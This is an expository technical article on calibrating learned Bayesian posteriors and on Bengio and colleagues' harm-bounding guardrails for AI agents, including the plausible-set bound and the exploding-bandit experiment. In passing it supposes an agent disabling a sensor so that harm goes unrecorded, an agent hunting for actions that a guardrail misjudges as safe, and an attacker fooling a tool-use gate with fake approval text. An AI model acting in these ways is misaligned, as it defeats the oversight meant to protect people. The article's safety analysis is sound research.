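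Ensembles helped in most settings but were not a complete fix. On the simple normal problem, they were not always more conservative than their average member. Training toward flatter minima of the loss helped some estimators and hurt others. Approximate Bayesian computation, which did poorly in the survey by Hermans and colleagues, stayed conservative on the normal problem and nearly so on SLCP. On the volatility model, no method was satisfactory at every level. The study did not test balancing or coverage penalties.

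Even a network that learns the exact posterior can be overconfident if the simulator is wrong. In the example with extra noise, the simulator assumes a standard deviation of 1, so the exact 95% interval is the average ±0.2. The average of the real data varies more than the simulator assumes, so the interval contains the true mean only 62% of the time.

A neural network adds a less predictable error to the one caused by a wrong model. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) compares a learned posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard method that samples from the posterior using the likelihood. The two agreed closely when the model was right and differed considerably when it was wrong. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) explains that MCMC with a wrong model still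 converges on an interpretable answer, the parameter value that brings the model closest to the real process in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Several newer methods are designed to make learned posteriors more robust. Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, model the discrepancy between simulated and observed data. Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, keep the trained network fixed and adjust the data summary it receives, so that data predicted from the summary better match the real observations. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) proves that posteriors from networks that learn the likelihood are not robust to outliers, and offers an alternative that is.

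These methods make assumptions about how reality differs from the simulator. The review *Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference* still describes misspecification as a critical challenge. Delaunoy recommends simulating new data from the estimated posterior and comparing them with the real observation, which may reveal a problem.

### Small changes aimed at the network

An observation that looks ordinary can still mislead a network. In *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023) searched for the small change to an observation that would alter the estimated posterior the most. They did this for 10,000 held-out observations on each of six benchmark tasks, using posterior estimators trained on 100,000 simulations. Barely visible changes produced posteriors that were confident about the wrong values. On every task, random changes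 of the same size did far less damage.

The exact posterior usually changes little when the data change little, so the fault was probably in the networks. The most damaging changes also differed between networks. On an epidemic model, however, the altered data showed infections rising again after they had almost died out. The simulator cannot produce this pattern, so misspecification may have contributed in that case.

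Ensembles barely helped, but a penalty on the Fisher information often kept posteriors conservative even under strong attacks. The Fisher information is the average squared slope of the log density with respect to the data, and the penalty resembles the slope penalty in DRO-NPE. With the penalty, training took about four times as long, and posteriors for unaltered data became wider, with a modest loss of accuracy. The penalty also worked on a 31-parameter model of a crab's nerve cells.

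Some networks are less sensitive to small changes in their data. *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022) reports that such changes hardly affected DINGO, a network that analyzes gravitational waves. This is partly because its first layer keeps mainly patterns found in clean signals. When the researchers allowed larger changes, they found an observation for which DINGO gave a wrong posterior. They caught the error by reweighting the network's samples with the exact likelihood, which left an effective sample size of only 0.006% of the number of draws. Most simulators do not provide a likelihood for this check.

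Bayesian neural networks are not a safe alternative. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found them highly susceptible to simple attacks, though they tested prediction tasks, not simulators. Deliberate attacks are unlikely for a telescope, but they matter more if an AI agent searches for actions that an estimator wrongly rates as safe.

### Correcting the regions after training

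A scientist can also correct a network's regions after training instead of making the network itself more cautious. If the network's 98% regions contain the truth in 95% of test simulations, the scientist can report them as 95% regions. The correction is exact only with unlimited test simulations.

Conformal prediction, which Patel and colleagues apply to learned posteriors, gives a guarantee with a limited number. For a 95% region and 99 held-out simulations, the steps are:

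1. Simulate 99 pairs that played no part in training.
2. Give each pair the score 1 / q(θ | x), which is high if the network considered the true value implausible.
3. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For a new observation, keep every parameter value whose score is at or below the cutoff.

In general, the cutoff for a region with coverage 1 − α is the k-th smallest of N scores, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Here k is 100 × 0.95 = 95. (Delaunoy's thesis misprints the multiplication as a division.) A 95% region requires at least 19 held-out simulations, because with fewer, k is greater than N.

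The guarantee follows from a counting argument. The new case brings the number of scores to 100, and if no two are equal, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The region contains the true value if the rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of exactly 95%. For other values of N, the coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(N + 1). These results don't depend on the quality of the network, but a poor network gives large regions.

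The argument assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. This assumption holds if the new observation comes from the same prior and simulator as the other 99. It generally fails for real data that the simulator cannot produce, so conformal prediction does not protect against misspecification.

The 95% is also an average over possible sets of 99 simulations, but a scientist has only one set. Vovk gives a formula for how much the coverage varies between sets. With the 95th score as the cutoff, the true coverage is below 95% for 44% of sets and below 90% for 2.5%. Using the 98th score instead reduces the 44% to 4% but makes the regions larger.

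Patel and colleagues state that with an exact posterior, their method would return the smallest 95% region for each observation. That is true only if the density at the edge of that region is the same for every observation. In the example with two instruments, a single density cutoff gives 98.4% coverage for the precise measurements and 91.6% for the crude ones, even if the network is exact and calibration data are unlimited. With tail mass as the score, the region keeps every value whose tail mass is at least the fifth smallest of the 99, and an exact network would have the same coverage for both instruments.

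Conformal prediction returns a region, not a corrected posterior. The region does not show how probability is distributed inside it, so anyone who needs a posterior mean or the probability of an outcome still has to use the uncorrected network. Balancing, coverage penalties and ensembles change the posterior itself.

The two approaches can be combined, though conformal prediction will usually remove extra caution as well as overconfidence. If a network's 95% regions contain the truth 99% of the time, conformal prediction shrinks them until their average coverage is about 95%. Someone who wants a margin of safety has to choose a higher coverage level.

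Patel and colleagues consider held-out data plentiful because one can always run the simulator again. But the cosmology simulations took about 800 processor hours each, so running 99 more would take about 79,000.

### Why no correction can cover every observation

Ideally, a 95% region would have 95% coverage for each observation separately. Vovk proves that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution of the data. A method that did would produce an infinitely large region at least 95% of the time for almost any observation whose exact value has zero probability, as is normal for continuous measurements. If the unknown quantity is one of a finite list of options, the region would include each option at least 95% of the time, however implausible that option was.

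This is because a finite set of cases almost never contains the exact observation in question. If the distribution changed only in a tiny neighborhood of that observation, so that the true parameter value there was enormous, the available cases would almost certainly look the same. Since the guarantee must also hold for the changed distribution, the region must already include the enormous value. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same kind of limit in a new way.

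The theorem applies to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. The exact posterior has the right coverage for every observation, and a method can do better if it relies on known properties of the simulator, such as normally distributed errors around a straight line. But its guarantee then depends on how accurate those assumptions are.

Weaker guarantees are possible without them. Vovk shows that computing a separate cutoff for each of several groups guarantees coverage within each group. In the opening example, this would raise coverage in the badly covered tenth to 95%, but getting 99 simulations from that group would take about 990 in total. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists this among several ways to get around part of the impossibility result. The scientist has to define the groups before looking at the calibration data. They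 can use a local coverage test to help choose the groups, as long as they then compute the cutoffs from fresh simulations.

Delaunoy concludes that guarantees for a particular observation may be unrealistic and proposes changing how scientists use the results. When an approximate posterior rules out a theory, they would treat the theory as improbable rather than refuted, and reconsider it if the approximation turns out to be poor.

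## Rejecting an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts harm

An AI agent that acts on a poor posterior may do irreversible harm, whereas a scientist can later return to a theory that the posterior ruled out too early. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024), Bengio wrote that we cannot risk a superintelligent AI making confidently wrong predictions about harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, August 2024) proposes a guardrail that rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it a high probability of harm. The paper, published in revised form at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, proves that under demanding assumptions, the guardrail's estimate is very likely to be at least as high as the true probability of harm. Bengio's later designs use a different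 rule.

### The committee member who is right

Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that tests of an AI system can reveal bad behavior but cannot rule it out. The guardrail therefore checks every action just before the agent takes it.

The guardrail starts with a list of theories, each a complete hypothesis about how the world produces data. Each theory has a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates as observations come in. Harm is a yes-or-no event, and each theory assigns it a probability for any action in any situation. For example, if a theory predicts that an action leads to a chemical spill with probability 0.3, and spills are always harmful and nothing else is, the harm probability under that theory is 0.3. The guardrail combines the theories' harm probabilities into one estimate and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds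 a threshold.

Bengio and colleagues explain how to combine different hypotheses' estimates of harm by imagining a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine of ten members put the chance of harm at 1% and the tenth puts it at 60%. The average is 6.9%, which passes a threshold of 10%, so the agent takes an action that is more likely than not to do harm if the tenth member is right. Using the highest estimate avoids this error because it can never be lower than the correct member's estimate.

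Some theories fit the data better than others, and if the guardrail rejected an action whenever any conceivable theory predicted harm, it would block almost everything. So it needs a rule for how plausible a theory must be before its prediction of harm can block an action.

### Three decision rules

Take four theories and an action with a rejection threshold of 0.1:

| Theory | Posterior | Harm probability | Posterior × harm | Posterior ÷ running total |
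|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.0300 | 0.105 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0450 | 0.05 |

The averaging rule uses the posterior predictive harm probability, the sum of the fourth column. This is 0.078, so the guardrail accepts the action.

The product rule selects the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as the estimate. Here that is theory D, whose harm probability is 0.90, so the guardrail rejects the action.

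The plausible-set rule ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps the n-th one if

P(n) ≥ κ × [P(1) + … + P(n)],

where κ is the plausibility cutoff (Bengio and colleagues write α). The last column of the table shows the quotient to compare with κ. The estimate is the highest harm probability among the theories that remain. At κ = 0.1, the set contains A, B and C, the estimate is 0.30, and the guardrail rejects the action. At κ = 0.2, only A and B remain, the estimate is 0.01, and the guardrail accepts it.

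How cautious it is to take the maximum predicted harm depends on which hypotheses the plausible set includes. With the larger cutoff, the plausible-set rule is less cautious than averaging because it excludes C and D, while the average still gives them some weight.

Averaging is calibrated if the posterior is exact and worlds are drawn from the prior, so 7.8% of the actions given a 7.8% probability of harm would do harm. But an agent acts in only one world, and if D is the true theory there, nine in ten actions like this one do harm. The agent may take several of them before the posterior shifts enough toward D.

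### The bound for independent data

Bengio and colleagues first consider observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If the true theory has a positive prior probability and no two theories describe the same distribution, the true theory's posterior probability converges to 1, so from some point on it is the most probable theory.

After that point, the product rule never underestimates harm. Write P* and h* for the posterior and harm probability of the true theory, and P′ and h′ for those of the theory that the rule picks. Then

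P* × h′ ≥ P′ × h′ ≥ P* × h*.

The left inequality holds because the true theory has the highest posterior, and the right one holds because the rule picks the highest product. Dividing by P* gives h′ ≥ h*.

The theorem does not specify when that point arrives. On average, each observation raises the log odds in favor of the true theory over a rival by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. If a coin is fair, reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about six tosses against the theory that it lands heads 90% of the time, and about 15,000 against the theory that it lands heads 51% of the time.

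Before then, the product rule can fail badly. Suppose a false theory has a posterior of 0.98 and predicts harm with probability 0.05, while the true theory has a posterior of 0.02 and predicts harm with probability 0.90. The products are 0.049 and 0.018, so the rule picks the false theory and accepts the action.

### The bound for dependent data

A learning agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it learns changes what it does and therefore what it sees next. The posterior of the true theory may then never converge to 1, but Bengio and colleagues show that it is unlikely ever to fall very far.

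The proof follows the inverse of that posterior, W = 1/P*. Suppose the next observation is z. The true theory gives z the probability p*(z), and the average over all theories, weighted by their posteriors, gives it m(z). Bayes' rule multiplies P* by p*(z)/m(z), so it multiplies W by m(z)/p*(z). Since z really does occur with probability p*(z), the expected new value of W is

W × Σ p*(z) × m(z)/p*(z) = W × Σ m(z) ≤ W,

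where the sums run over the observations that are possible under the true theory. A quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current one is a supermartingale.

For example, suppose the true hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and the only rival is that it lands heads 90% of the time. With equal priors, W starts at 2. Heads lowers the posterior of the true hypothesis to 0.357 and raises W to 2.8. Tails raises the posterior to 0.833 and lowers W to 1.2. The average of 2.8 and 1.2 is 2, W's starting value.

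Ville's inequality (1939) implies that such a quantity, if it is never negative, has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c times its starting value. Otherwise someone could buy it like a share, sell it when it reached that level, and make a profit on average. Setting c = 1/δ gives the central result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

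No better general bound is possible. Suppose the first observation is a 1 with probability 0.05 under the true theory and with certainty under a rival, and the two theories make identical predictions from then on. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01, its posterior has a 5% chance of dropping to 0.0005 at the first step and staying there however much data follows.

The resulting bound on harm is weak. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability is at most the highest product of a theory's posterior and its predicted harm probability, divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. If the four theories in the table started with equal priors of 0.25 and δ is 0.05, the bound is 0.045/0.0125 = 3.6, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The average can provide a guarantee in the same way, but only if the guardrail lowers its threshold from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.0125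 = 0.00125.

The plausible set gives a much stronger bound. Suppose κ is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory is always above κ. The running total in the definition of the set is never more than 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least κ belongs to the set. In that case, the true theory is always in the set, so the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true harm probability.

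Unlike expected coverage, this guarantee holds for the true theory, not just on average over the prior, and it holds at all times and for all actions at once. As long as the true theory is in the set and the probabilities are exact, an agent that searches through millions of actions will not find one whose probability of harm the guardrail underestimates.

### How small the cutoff must be

Neither cutoff used with the table is low enough to guarantee 95% assurance. With equal priors of 0.25, κ = 0.1 gives an assurance of only 1 − 0.1/0.25 = 60%, and κ = 0.2 gives 20%. An assurance of 95% requires κ below 0.0125. The set then contains all four theories, and the estimate is 0.90.

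The team's own experiment used 1,024 equally likely theories, so κ must be below 0.00005. At that cutoff, a theory leaves the set only after the data reduce its probability to less than a twentieth of its starting value. That is manageable, since a theory that keeps assigning observations half the probability that the theories assign on average will be removed after about five observations.

A prior over more realistic theories can require a tiny κ. In Bengio's later Scientist AI proposal, the prior halves with every extra bit needed to write a theory down. If the true theory takes 100 bits, its prior is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and κ must be below 4 × 10⁻³². Adding a 30-bit clause to the true theory, under which any new kind of action ends in disaster, gives a theory about a billion times less probable than the true one but still easily in the plausible set. No past observation contradicts this theory,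 so more data will not remove it, and the guardrail will block every new kind of action. Bengio and colleagues describe how to limit such overcaution as an open problem.

One solution, which Cohen and Hutter (2020) suggest in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, is to let a trusted mentor act first and use the resulting posterior as the new prior. If the true theory then has a weight of 0.5, a cutoff just below 0.025 is enough, and the disaster theory is excluded. But nobody can check the true theory's weight without knowing which theory is true.

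The bound does not apply if the true theory is not on the list. Suppose a coin is fair, but the system considers only a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 40% of the time. Whenever heads lead by 12, the odds are about 130 to 1 in favor of the first coin, and whenever tails lead by 12, they favor the second by the same amount. The posterior will swing between these two false theories forever, often putting nearly all its weight on one of them. If only one of them predicts harm from an action, the guardrail's decision will depend on how far heads or tails happen to be ahead at the time.

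*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the bound, asks whether anyone could enforce such assumptions without already assuming the safety they are supposed to establish. The coin example suggests that they would be hard to enforce by looking at the posterior, because a confident posterior is not evidence that the list of hypotheses includes the true one.

The theorem also requires the exact posterior, but a trained network only approximates it and may give the true theory too little weight. Finding the plausible set is even harder, because it requires the harm probability of every theory above the cutoff, including very improbable ones that a network trained to sample from the posterior would almost never produce.

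### Harm and recorded harm

The proposal needs data about harm, but it does not require anyone to write down a complete safety rule. Bengio and colleagues leave the source of those data to future work, and data from any source may contain errors.

Two theories might differ only in whether the harm variable stands for harm that has occurred or harm that someone or something has recorded. As long as the records are accurate, both theories give every observation the same probability. Bayes' rule then multiplies both priors by the same factor, so the ratio of the posteriors stays equal to the ratio of the priors, no matter how many accurate records are observed.

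The two theories make different predictions about an action that disables a sensor and then does damage. Suppose "recorded harm" has a posterior of 0.95 and gives this action a harm probability of 0.01, while "harm" has a posterior of 0.05 and gives it 0.95. The posterior-weighted average is 0.057, so an averaging guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 allows the action. A plausible set with κ = 0.04 contains both theories, so a guardrail that rejects an action if any theory in the set predicts harm blocks this one. Bengio and colleagues prove that both theories stay in the set for as long as the records remain accurate, with a probability that approaches 1 as κ shrinks.

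The protection lasts only until the first failure. If the agent disables the sensor and damage occurs, the record will show no damage. That record had a probability of 0.05 under the "harm" theory and 0.99 under "recorded harm", so the posterior of "harm" falls from 5% to 0.3%, below the cutoff. The guardrail would then let the agent do the same thing again, even though "harm" correctly predicted the damage.

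### The pessimistic agent of 2020

Cohen was a lead author of both the guardrail proposal and the 2020 work with Marcus Hutter that it grew out of. The agent in the 2020 work assumes the worst case among its models of the world, reversing an earlier idea from Peter Sunehag and Hutter, who described an agent that explores by assuming the best case.

Cohen and Hutter's agent learns from rewards. It ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and selects the most probable ones, in order, until they cover more than a fraction β of the posterior, such as 95%. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It lets a mentor choose instead when the mentor might do much better or when every plan's worst-case expected reward is zero.

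The main safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. Suppose one of the agent's models matches the true world until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever. This model and the true one make the same predictions until the event, so its posterior stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. By the same argument about inverse posteriors, the true model's posterior is unlikely to fall far. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore keeps consulting the zero-reward model. Any plan that starts by causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or defers.

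The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior of the true model and c is the prior of the doomsday model as a fraction of w. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, an assurance of 95% requires β = 0.99995.

Cohen and Hutter sum up their results in the phrase "pessimists respect precedent". Nobody needs to describe the catastrophe to this agent, or even be able to recognize it. The theorem requires only that the event be simple enough to compute for the list to include a matching doomsday model. The same reasoning applies to harmless and even beneficial novelties.

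Like the 2020 agent, the 2024 guardrail uses the worst case over plausible theories, but it does not use rewards. It can therefore check the actions of any agent, but unlike the 2020 agent, it needs a definition of harm.

It also selects theories more sparingly, using a method that Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda used in 2022 for agents that learn by imitation. If 100 theories are equally probable, the 2020 rule with β = 0.95 selects 96 of them, while the plausible set at κ = 0.05 contains 20. Both always include any theory with more than 5% of the posterior. In this example, no theory has that much, and an arbitrary tie-break determines which 20 the guardrail uses.

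### From the worst case back to the average

Bengio and colleagues set out a larger plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025). Their proposed Scientist AI would explain the world and answer questions about it without having goals of its own. One of its uses would be as a guardrail for AI agents.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* presents averaging over all plausible explanations, instead of betting on one, as the main safety advantage of the Bayesian approach. But its proposed guardrail would also block an action if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. One version estimates the probability that an output violates at least one plausible interpretation. Taken literally, this is even stricter than using the highest probability of violation under any single interpretation. If an output has a 6% chance of violating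 each of two interpretations, and never violates both, the total is 12%, while the maximum is 6%. The plan does not include a plausibility cutoff or a proof for this rule.

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, has developed the plan further. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language, and a guardrail that decides whether to release its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The network estimates a 55% chance that they would, then a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system withholds the answer.

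This guardrail averages the probability of harm over all theories instead of checking each theory in a plausible set, so a correct theory that predicts harm can be outweighed by the others. The 2026 design relies on a conservative threshold and on "epistemic caution", which means that the network should rarely be confident where the exact posterior is not. This protects against errors in approximating the posterior, but in the committee example the problem is the exact average itself.

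The guardrail also uses a different threshold: it withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by a set amount or more, compared with withholding it. In the example with four theories, suppose the probability of harm is 0.1% if the system does nothing and 7.8% if it acts. Acting raises the odds of harm 85-fold, so a tenfold limit would block the action, which the averaging rule accepted at a threshold of 0.1. If the probability of harm is 5% even when the system does nothing, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.6, and the guardrail allows the action.

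A relative threshold makes sense where some harm is likely anyway, since an absolute threshold would block every action. But the ten-fold limit would allow an action that raises the probability of harm from 30% to 70%. The comparison also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge is not always true.

The training data in the 2026 design separate the fact that someone made a claim from the claim itself, whose truth the network has to infer. A question about harm should then be about whether harm occurs, rather than whether someone reports it. The team assumes that the network will understand such questions as intended, but wants to test this. The team also says the design only partly solves the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

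Unlike the 2024 bound, the new theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous network, meaning one whose guarded use would raise the odds of harm too much according to the exact posterior. That probability is at most the largest share of dangerous networks among untrained ones with similar losses, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. Nobody can compute either number directly.

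Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For a chatbot that harms 100 users through 100 misjudged replies each, they calculate a share of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, assuming each error has a 1% chance and is independent of the others. They stress that the figure is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small almost entirely because it assumes independence, since one misjudgment that applied to every user could cause all 10,000 errors.

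The 2024 bound was on the true probability of harm, whereas the 2026 theorem measures safety against the posterior. A network that reproduces the posterior perfectly therefore counts as safe even if the posterior misses a hazard because of gaps in the data. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and addresses one risk, which is that the predictor itself develops hidden goals.

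The safety case also needs the exact posterior to be safe over a series of decisions, and checking each decision separately does not ensure this. If each answer may raise the log-odds of harm by up to 0.1 and the increases add up, 50 answers can multiply the odds by 148.

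## What caution costs a guarded agent

The plausible-set theorem limits how far a guardrail can underestimate harm, but not how far it can overestimate it, and overestimates can block useful actions. Bengio and colleagues measured both kinds of error in a small game where they could compute every posterior exactly. With the most cautious settings, the agent avoided most disasters but earned little reward. Moderate settings did about as well as averaging over theories.

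### The exploding bandit

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, without knowing each arm's average reward. This bandit has ten arms, and the agent can see which of ten features each arm has. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list. Individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a theory. The agent gives them equal probability at first and updates those probabilities after every reward. It chooses arms at random but favors those with higher expected rewards.

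An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but the bandit explodes and the episode ends if any reward exceeds a limit. The limit is the expected average reward of the best arm, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this limit to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. Before each step, a guardrail rejects every arm whose estimated probability of causing an explosion exceeds a threshold. If it rejects all ten arms, the episode ends.

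Across random bandits, the limit works out at about 4.1. The table shows what would happen if an agent kept pulling the same arm.

| Arm's average reward | Explosion risk per pull | Risk over 25 pulls | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 2% | 25 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 35% | 41 |
| 3 | 13% | 97% | 22 |
| 4 | 45% | almost 100% | 9 |
| 5 | 81% | almost 100% | 6 |

Some caution therefore pays for itself here, because an explosion ends the agent's income.

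The team compared the plausible-set rule at various cutoffs κ with the product rule, the posterior average and a "cheating" guardrail that knows the true theory. They ran 10,000 episodes per setting and plotted average deaths (explosions) and rewards:

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Near zero at low thresholds, high at 0.1 | Generally higher than with averaging |
| Posterior average | Zero at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with cheating |
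| Plausible set, κ near 0 | Few, even at higher thresholds | Low |
| Plausible set, middling κ | Similar to averaging, sometimes higher | Similar to averaging, sometimes lower |
| Plausible set, κ near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, then falling as early deaths mount |
| Product rule | Few | Low |

No cutoff was clearly better than averaging, and how well averaging did depended on the details of the game. In the August 2024 version of the experiment, Bengio and colleagues set the limit at the true average of the best arm in each episode. At higher thresholds, averaging then led to only slightly more deaths than cheating did.

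### Why small cutoffs reject almost everything

An assurance of 95% requires κ below 0.00005, so the plausible set initially contains all 1,024 theories. Under the theory that every feature adds to the reward, an arm with three features has an average reward of 3 and a 13% risk of exploding. That risk is too high for a threshold of 0.1, so only arms with at most two features pass.

In 57% of random bandits, none of the ten arms has so few features, and the episode ends before the first step. Averaging gives an arm with four features a risk of 7% and one with five features 14%, so it allows arms with up to four features. Fewer than 1% of episodes then end before the first step.

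The product rule makes the same first decision as the plausible-set rule with a tiny κ. When all theories are equally probable, the theory with the highest product is the one that predicts the most harm. This helps explain why the two rules behaved so similarly.

Large cutoffs fail in the opposite way, by underestimating risk. At κ = 0.1, the set initially contains only ten of the 1,024 theories, picked by a tie-break, so the true theory is unlikely to be among them. When Bengio and colleagues tested the estimates with an agent that picked arms at random, without rejections or explosions, large cutoffs usually underestimated the risk of arms whose true risk was 0.5.

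Across all arms, the estimates were high enough far more often than the theorem's guaranteed frequency of 1 − 1,024κ, which reaches zero at a κ of about 0.001. At large cutoffs, however, this was mainly because of the less dangerous arms. A high overall rate of overestimation offers little protection if the underestimates are concentrated on the arms most likely to explode.

The experiment favors the guardrail in that the true theory is always on the list and the posterior is exact. It is also a hard test, because episodes are short and the harm comes from high rewards. It shows how the rules can fail, but not how much an agent doing ordinary work would lose by being cautious.

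### A limit per step and the risk per episode

A threshold of 0.1 offers weak protection over 25 steps. If every action has a 10% risk, the probability of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. The actual probability depends on which actions are available. With a limit of 4.1 in the bandit, the riskiest arm that the cheating guardrail allows at this threshold has a risk of only 1.7%, but pulling it 25 times still gives a 35% chance of at least one explosion.

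*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes a gate for AI agents that use tools. The gate divides the risk allowed for a whole episode equally among the steps and sets its cutoff from the scores of known violations. Keeping the total risk below 5% over 25 steps limits each step to a risk of 0.002, which requires at least 499 labeled violations. With fewer, the gate blocks everything. The guarantee that the total risk stays below the limit also assumes that new violations resemble the labeled ones. An attacker can break that assumption, for example by adding text that claims someone has already approved the action.

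Splitting a risk budget equally across steps wastes part of it when most steps are nearly harmless. A 5% budget over 25 steps allows 0.2% per step. If the first 24 steps each carry a risk of 0.01%, a last action with a 4% risk would still keep the total under 5%, but the fixed limit would block it. In their 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues mention both a fixed limit and a running budget, but leave the latter to future work.

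### The price of a rejected action

Suppose an action yields a reward of 1 and harm subtracts 100. If the true probability of harm is p, the action is worth 1 − 100p on average, so the agent should take it when p is below 0.01. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would decide correctly if its estimates were exact. If they are five times too high, it rejects every action with a true p above 0.002. Each time it rejects an action with p = 0.005, the agent loses 0.5 on average.

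The plausible-set rule inflates some estimates more than others, especially for unfamiliar actions, on which plausible theories disagree. Raising the threshold to 0.05 therefore doesn't solve the problem, as it would if every estimate were exactly five times too high.

Wrongly accepting an action can be far worse than wrongly rejecting one. Accepting an action with p = 0.5 loses 49 on average, as much as 98 wrongful rejections that lose 0.5 each. Suppose a cautious guardrail rejects a group of actions that an averaging guardrail would accept, and each action has a true p of either 0.005 or 0.5. Rejecting the group is better on average if more than about 1 in 100 of the actions have a p of 0.5.

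How much worse underestimates are than overestimates also depends on what the agent usually proposes. If true harm probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, estimates five times too low cause 25 times as much loss as estimates five times too high. If each tenfold range, such as 0.001 to 0.01 or 0.01 to 0.1, contains the same number of actions, the ratio is only about 3. Pessimism therefore has less of an advantage for an agent that mostly does low-risk work.

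These calculations assume that rejecting an action loses only that action's value. When inaction is risky too, the agent needs a safe default, and the break-even risk rises. If doing nothing has a 0.3% chance of the same harm, the action is worth taking at a risk of up to 1.3%.

Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Gaskett found that planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Gaskett proposed a milder rule that assumes the worst action will occur at each future step only with some probability.

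Better estimates would reduce both kinds of error, but no guardrail can eliminate both in general. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every program in a nontrivial dangerous set without also blocking some harmless ones. The proof does not establish how many harmless programs a guardrail has to block, so it does not rule out a guardrail that is rarely wrong in practice.

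### More data

Data make a worst-case estimate less extreme by ruling out theories. In the bandit, if two theories predict average rewards for an arm that differ by 1, each pull shifts the log odds toward the correct theory by 0.5 nats on average. It therefore takes about six pulls to make the correct theory 20 times as probable as the other, and an episode of 25 steps has little room for such tests. The guardrail also blocks the arms with the most features, and pulling those arms would reveal the most about the hidden list.

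Safe exploration is possible under stronger assumptions. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone et al., 2025) combines a safety filter with a learned model of a physical system. When the filter can't certify any action, the method explores in a way that helps to restore safety. The paper proves that this works without a prior model or a backup controller, provided that the true system belongs to a particular class of functions (a reproducing kernel Hilbert space). In typical classes of this kind, nearby inputs give similar results, so one observation also gives information about nearby inputs. This kind of inference isn't available with a list of arbitrary theories, because the list can include the theory that any new kind of action ends in disaster.

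### Mentors and requests for help

Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior could limit overcaution, but they did not test this. In the bandit, the most cautious guardrail rejects all ten arms in 57% of cases. A mentor could pull the first arm in those cases, and the agent could learn from the result.

The idea comes from Cohen and Hutter's 2020 pessimistic agent. At each step, the agent samples a world model and a mentor model from its posteriors and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent asks the mentor to choose the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of it asking the mentor falls to zero.

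The agent can even outperform its mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0.5. In the long run, the agent picks the better action more than half the time, no matter how pessimistic it is.

These results require the true world and the mentor's policy to be on the agent's lists with positive prior probability, and every true reward to exceed some positive minimum. They also assume that the agent can compute its posterior, which is feasible only for very simple sets of models. The guarantees about reward and asking hold only in the limit, so we cannot tell from them how many questions the agent will ask first. The safety theorem does not rule out a catastrophe caused by the mentor.

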